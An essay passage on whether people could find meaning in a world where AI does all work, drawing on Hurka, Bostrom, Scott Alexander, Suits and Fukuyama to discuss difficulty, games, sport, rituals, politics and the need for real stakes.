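### Why difficulty might matter

Hurka thinks achieving something difficult is good in itself. Building a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace usually isn't, and the main difference seems to be how hard they are. He also uses Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that can give people the pleasure of any activity they want. Someone in the machine might believe they were climbing Everest without having climbed anything. If that seems like a loss, people must care about reaching goals as well as about the feeling of reaching them.

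Hurka illustrates the value of an achievement with a count. Each goal a person reaches is worth 1, plus 1 for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber carries four loads up a mountain, uses two loads to set up each of two camps, and uses the camps to reach the summit. The loads are worth 1 each, the camps 3 each and the summit 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected errands would be worth only 7, and a helicopter ride to the summit would be worth about 1. If a storm stopped the climber just below the top, the climb would be worth 10.

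The count doesn't depend on whether anyone needed the climber to reach the summit, so a game can score as highly as a job. Filling in a very long form would also score highly, though Hurka partly avoids this by giving little credit for repetitive steps and more for varied ones. He adds that people who choose a game because it is hard gain a second good, the love of something worth loving. A professional golfer who cares only about the prize money doesn't gain this second good.

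If difficulty were all that mattered, people would have little reason to play against one another, because an AI opponent could provide exactly the right level of it.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, people lose paid work but can still do other useful things. He thinks they could adapt if societies developed a leisure culture that taught them to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation. Cuthbertson reports in *AI and the meaning of life* that this would involve overhauling the whole school curriculum, which now prepares children to be useful.

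Deep redundancy extends to unpaid effort. Bostrom suggests that if an AI could look after children better than their parents, parents might slightly harm a child each time they insisted on doing it themselves. On Clearer Thinking, he compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and wondered what would give people's lives shape if those needs disappeared.

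One of his answers is artificial purpose. People can set themselves an arbitrary goal that includes limits on how they reach it. Golfers already do this, but in a solved world they would also have to rule out letting an AI guide their swing, and perhaps editing a champion's skill into their brains.

Other people's wishes could provide a less arbitrary purpose. If Ana wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Ana to do something for him herself, no machine can do it for her. Greenberg, the podcast's host, gave the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple could be disappointed that their friend hadn't put any thought into it. Bostrom thinks many traditions work the same way, because a community wouldn't be keeping up a ritual if it built robots to perform it.

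When a village choir sings at a funeral, the mourners want their neighbours to sing, and a flawless recording wouldn't give them that. Wishes like this are a strong reason to expect people to go on cooperating. Bostrom suspects that many such "quiet values" exist, including honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which the sun outshines by day. Urgent needs may hide these values now, and people might reasonably care about them more once those needs were gone.

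Philosophers disagree about whether this would be enough for a meaningful life. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, meaning requires a person to produce something of value, which people in deep utopia could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom, objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against the pleasure and beauty that would replace it, without which nobody can tell whether the exchange is worth making.

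### Would sport still be exciting?

Scott Alexander is less hopeful about games. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands how biology and training produce a champion. If a computer could read an athlete's genes, prescribe the perfect training and predict exactly how much they would lift in two years, the winner would be whoever followed the programme most faithfully. In Alexander's example, one contender loses the gold medal because they missed a session for their mother's funeral.

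For team sports, he expects a forecast such as a 78.6 percent chance of victory. That alone would hardly ruin a match, because chess fans already have similar forecasts and players still compete. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, so a 226-point lead gives an expected score of 78.6 percent. Even a perfect forecast would spoil a match only for people who heard it, and fans who record a match already try to avoid learning the score.

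Designed bodies are a harder problem, because the richest athletes could buy the best robot body and win. Organisers could ban unfair advantages, but Alexander thinks it would be difficult even to define one when every body was engineered or selected, and he expects sporting talent to become mostly skill at arguing over the rules.

Motor racing suggests that a sport can survive this. Teams compete using machines, organisers restrict the cars, and engineers look for loopholes, yet people still care who wins. Future organisers could give every athlete the same body or assign bodies by lot. They would need to inspect the athletes, and the athletes would need to accept the inspections, so fair competition would require a lot of coordination.

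### Chess and Go

Machines have been unbeatable at chess for years, yet interest in the game has grown since IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*. Tournament organisers forbid players to consult a computer, which is the kind of rule Suits described. The Economist also reports that computers can comfortably beat people at e-sports, or professional video-game contests, but cites a forecast that revenue will grow by 20 percent a year and reach nearly $11 billion by 2032. If the forecast is right, many people will still pay to watch human players.

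In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Lee retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an opponent nobody could defeat. Other professionals kept competing, and many now study with AI. A machine's superiority may therefore matter little to people who want to beat their human rivals, but a great deal to someone who wants to be the best there is.

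These cases are evidence that people can enjoy a contest that machines would win. They are weaker evidence that games could fill a whole life, because most players have other things to do and the best ones earn money and fame. The internet has also made chess easier to play and watch, so its growth might have happened anyway.

An article from IEET, a technology think tank, describes games people might play after the end of work, which would bring neither income nor status but might still be valuable. People would probably admire the winners, though, so players would still compete for status and have a reason to cheat, as they do now.

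### Purposes made to order

Some of the purposes people could give one another seem contrived to Alexander. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless a friend climbed Everest, and could alter their own brain to make sure of it. The friend would have to climb the mountain to spare the first person misery. The first person would also have a purpose, because they had given the friend one. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* lists such a "gift of purpose" among the solutions Bostrom considers.

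The scheme is like a firefighter starting fires to have something to put out. Ordinary requests don't depend on someone needing something to do. A girl wants her father to come to the school play because she loves him, and she would want it just as much if he were busy. We can test other purposes by asking whether the wish would still exist if nobody lacked things to do. The wedding speech and the village choir pass this test, but the Everest pledge does not.

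Alexander thinks religious and ancestral rituals are Bostrom's best suggestion for people who want to make a difference that nobody has set up for them artificially. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on a believer's behalf. But he worries that superintelligent people might work out which religion, if any, was true. Believers would lose their reason to worship if none were, and if one were, going to church might become as routine as filing a tax return. This worry applies less to people who keep a ritual because their grandmother asked them to.

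AI companions could be a greater threat to such purposes. Greenberg told Bostrom about a friend who preferred discussing her problems with him over an AI, but preferred an AI to some of her other friends. If people stopped caring whether their companions were human, they would need much less from one another. Bostrom wondered whether his generation's unease about this came only from its upbringing. He also pointed out that some artificial companions might be conscious. If so, people might still have friends to care for, though not human ones.

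### Someone still has to make the rules

Politics would probably remain a real task. Alexander thinks it could be a source of meaning in deep utopia, and notes that many philosophers have called it the most human activity. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, what should happen when a climber enters a zone without rescue and then regrets it. They could require a safe word that always brought help, but some climbers would feel that this removed the danger they came for.

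Other zones would raise harder questions. Alexander imagines people who have learned the truth about God and want to forget it, so they enter a place where someone erases the knowledge and lowers their intelligence so they can't rediscover it. They couldn't ask to leave if they no longer knew that anywhere else existed. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to wake them after a fixed time, and whether their earlier consent still counted. Others might want a farm where they would go hungry if the corn failed. Separate communities could try different rules, but outsiders would still have to decide whether to intervene if a farmer's children were starving.

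If people want to live under rules they have chosen for themselves, a machine can't do the choosing for them. Politics would therefore give people something to argue about and work on together, with consequences if they got it wrong. This is also worrying, because anyone who needed political battles for a sense of purpose would have a reason to keep disputes going.

Suits imagined something similar at the end of *The Grasshopper*, which Mitchell quotes. The utopians decide that lives spent on mere games are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and then outlaw the computer-built ones. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry is essential. This gives them back their purpose, but people who were happy with computer-built houses can no longer choose them.

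### Do people need something real at stake?

Even Hurka considers games a lesser good than equally difficult work that helps someone. He thinks Kasparov deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela, whose struggle helped free a country. A world that had solved its problems would have no such work left. If a button could cure every disease, people could still perform complicated medical procedures as a game, but they could never save a patient who would otherwise have died.

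In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that people want recognition as well as comfort. Some want recognition as equals, which a liberal democracy can offer everyone, while others want recognition as superior. Fukuyama thought business, sport and mountaineering could absorb much of this ambition. But he feared that people with no just cause left to fight for might fight against peace and prosperity out of boredom. He pointed to the crowds that welcomed war in 1914.

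Suits tells a story, which Mitchell discusses at length, about two such people. Ivan and Abdul are retired generals living in a town called Rien-à-faire, French for "nothing to do". They take up games but find the rules arbitrary, so they cheat more and more outrageously until they can no longer play any game. They reason that the only contest left without artificial limits is a fight to the death, though they don't hate each other and used to enjoy talking over their old campaigns. Suits's grasshopper replies that their plan contains a rule after all, because they have agreed not to start before dawn.

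One objection to admiring this kind of struggle is that it romanticises harm. Mandela's achievement required a government that oppressed millions of people, most of whom got no glory from resisting it. A doctor's satisfaction in saving lives requires patients in danger, but nobody would reintroduce smallpox to give doctors a greater sense of purpose. The philosopher G. E. Moore, whom Hurka cites, similarly thought that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, even though he considered it better than compassion for imaginary pain. Hurka accepts that a utopia of games might be better on balance, despite lacking some goods.

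Much of today's effort also has less at stake than its defenders suggest. Executives devote their careers to getting people to drink Coke rather than Pepsi. Hurka sees no intrinsic value in that outcome, but he thinks the work can still be worthwhile because, like a game, it is difficult. These executives might therefore lose less in a solved world than they feared.

These replies are convincing about what people should want, but they don't show that everyone would be content without real stakes. Some people who wanted danger could climb without a rope, which would mainly put themselves at risk. A person who wanted to dominate others would need somebody to lose, and might not be satisfied with an opponent who could leave at any time. Such people could be very rare and still be dangerous. If one person in a million felt as Ivan and Abdul did, a world of 8 billion would contain 8,000 of them,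 and everyone else would have to keep them from getting powerful weapons.
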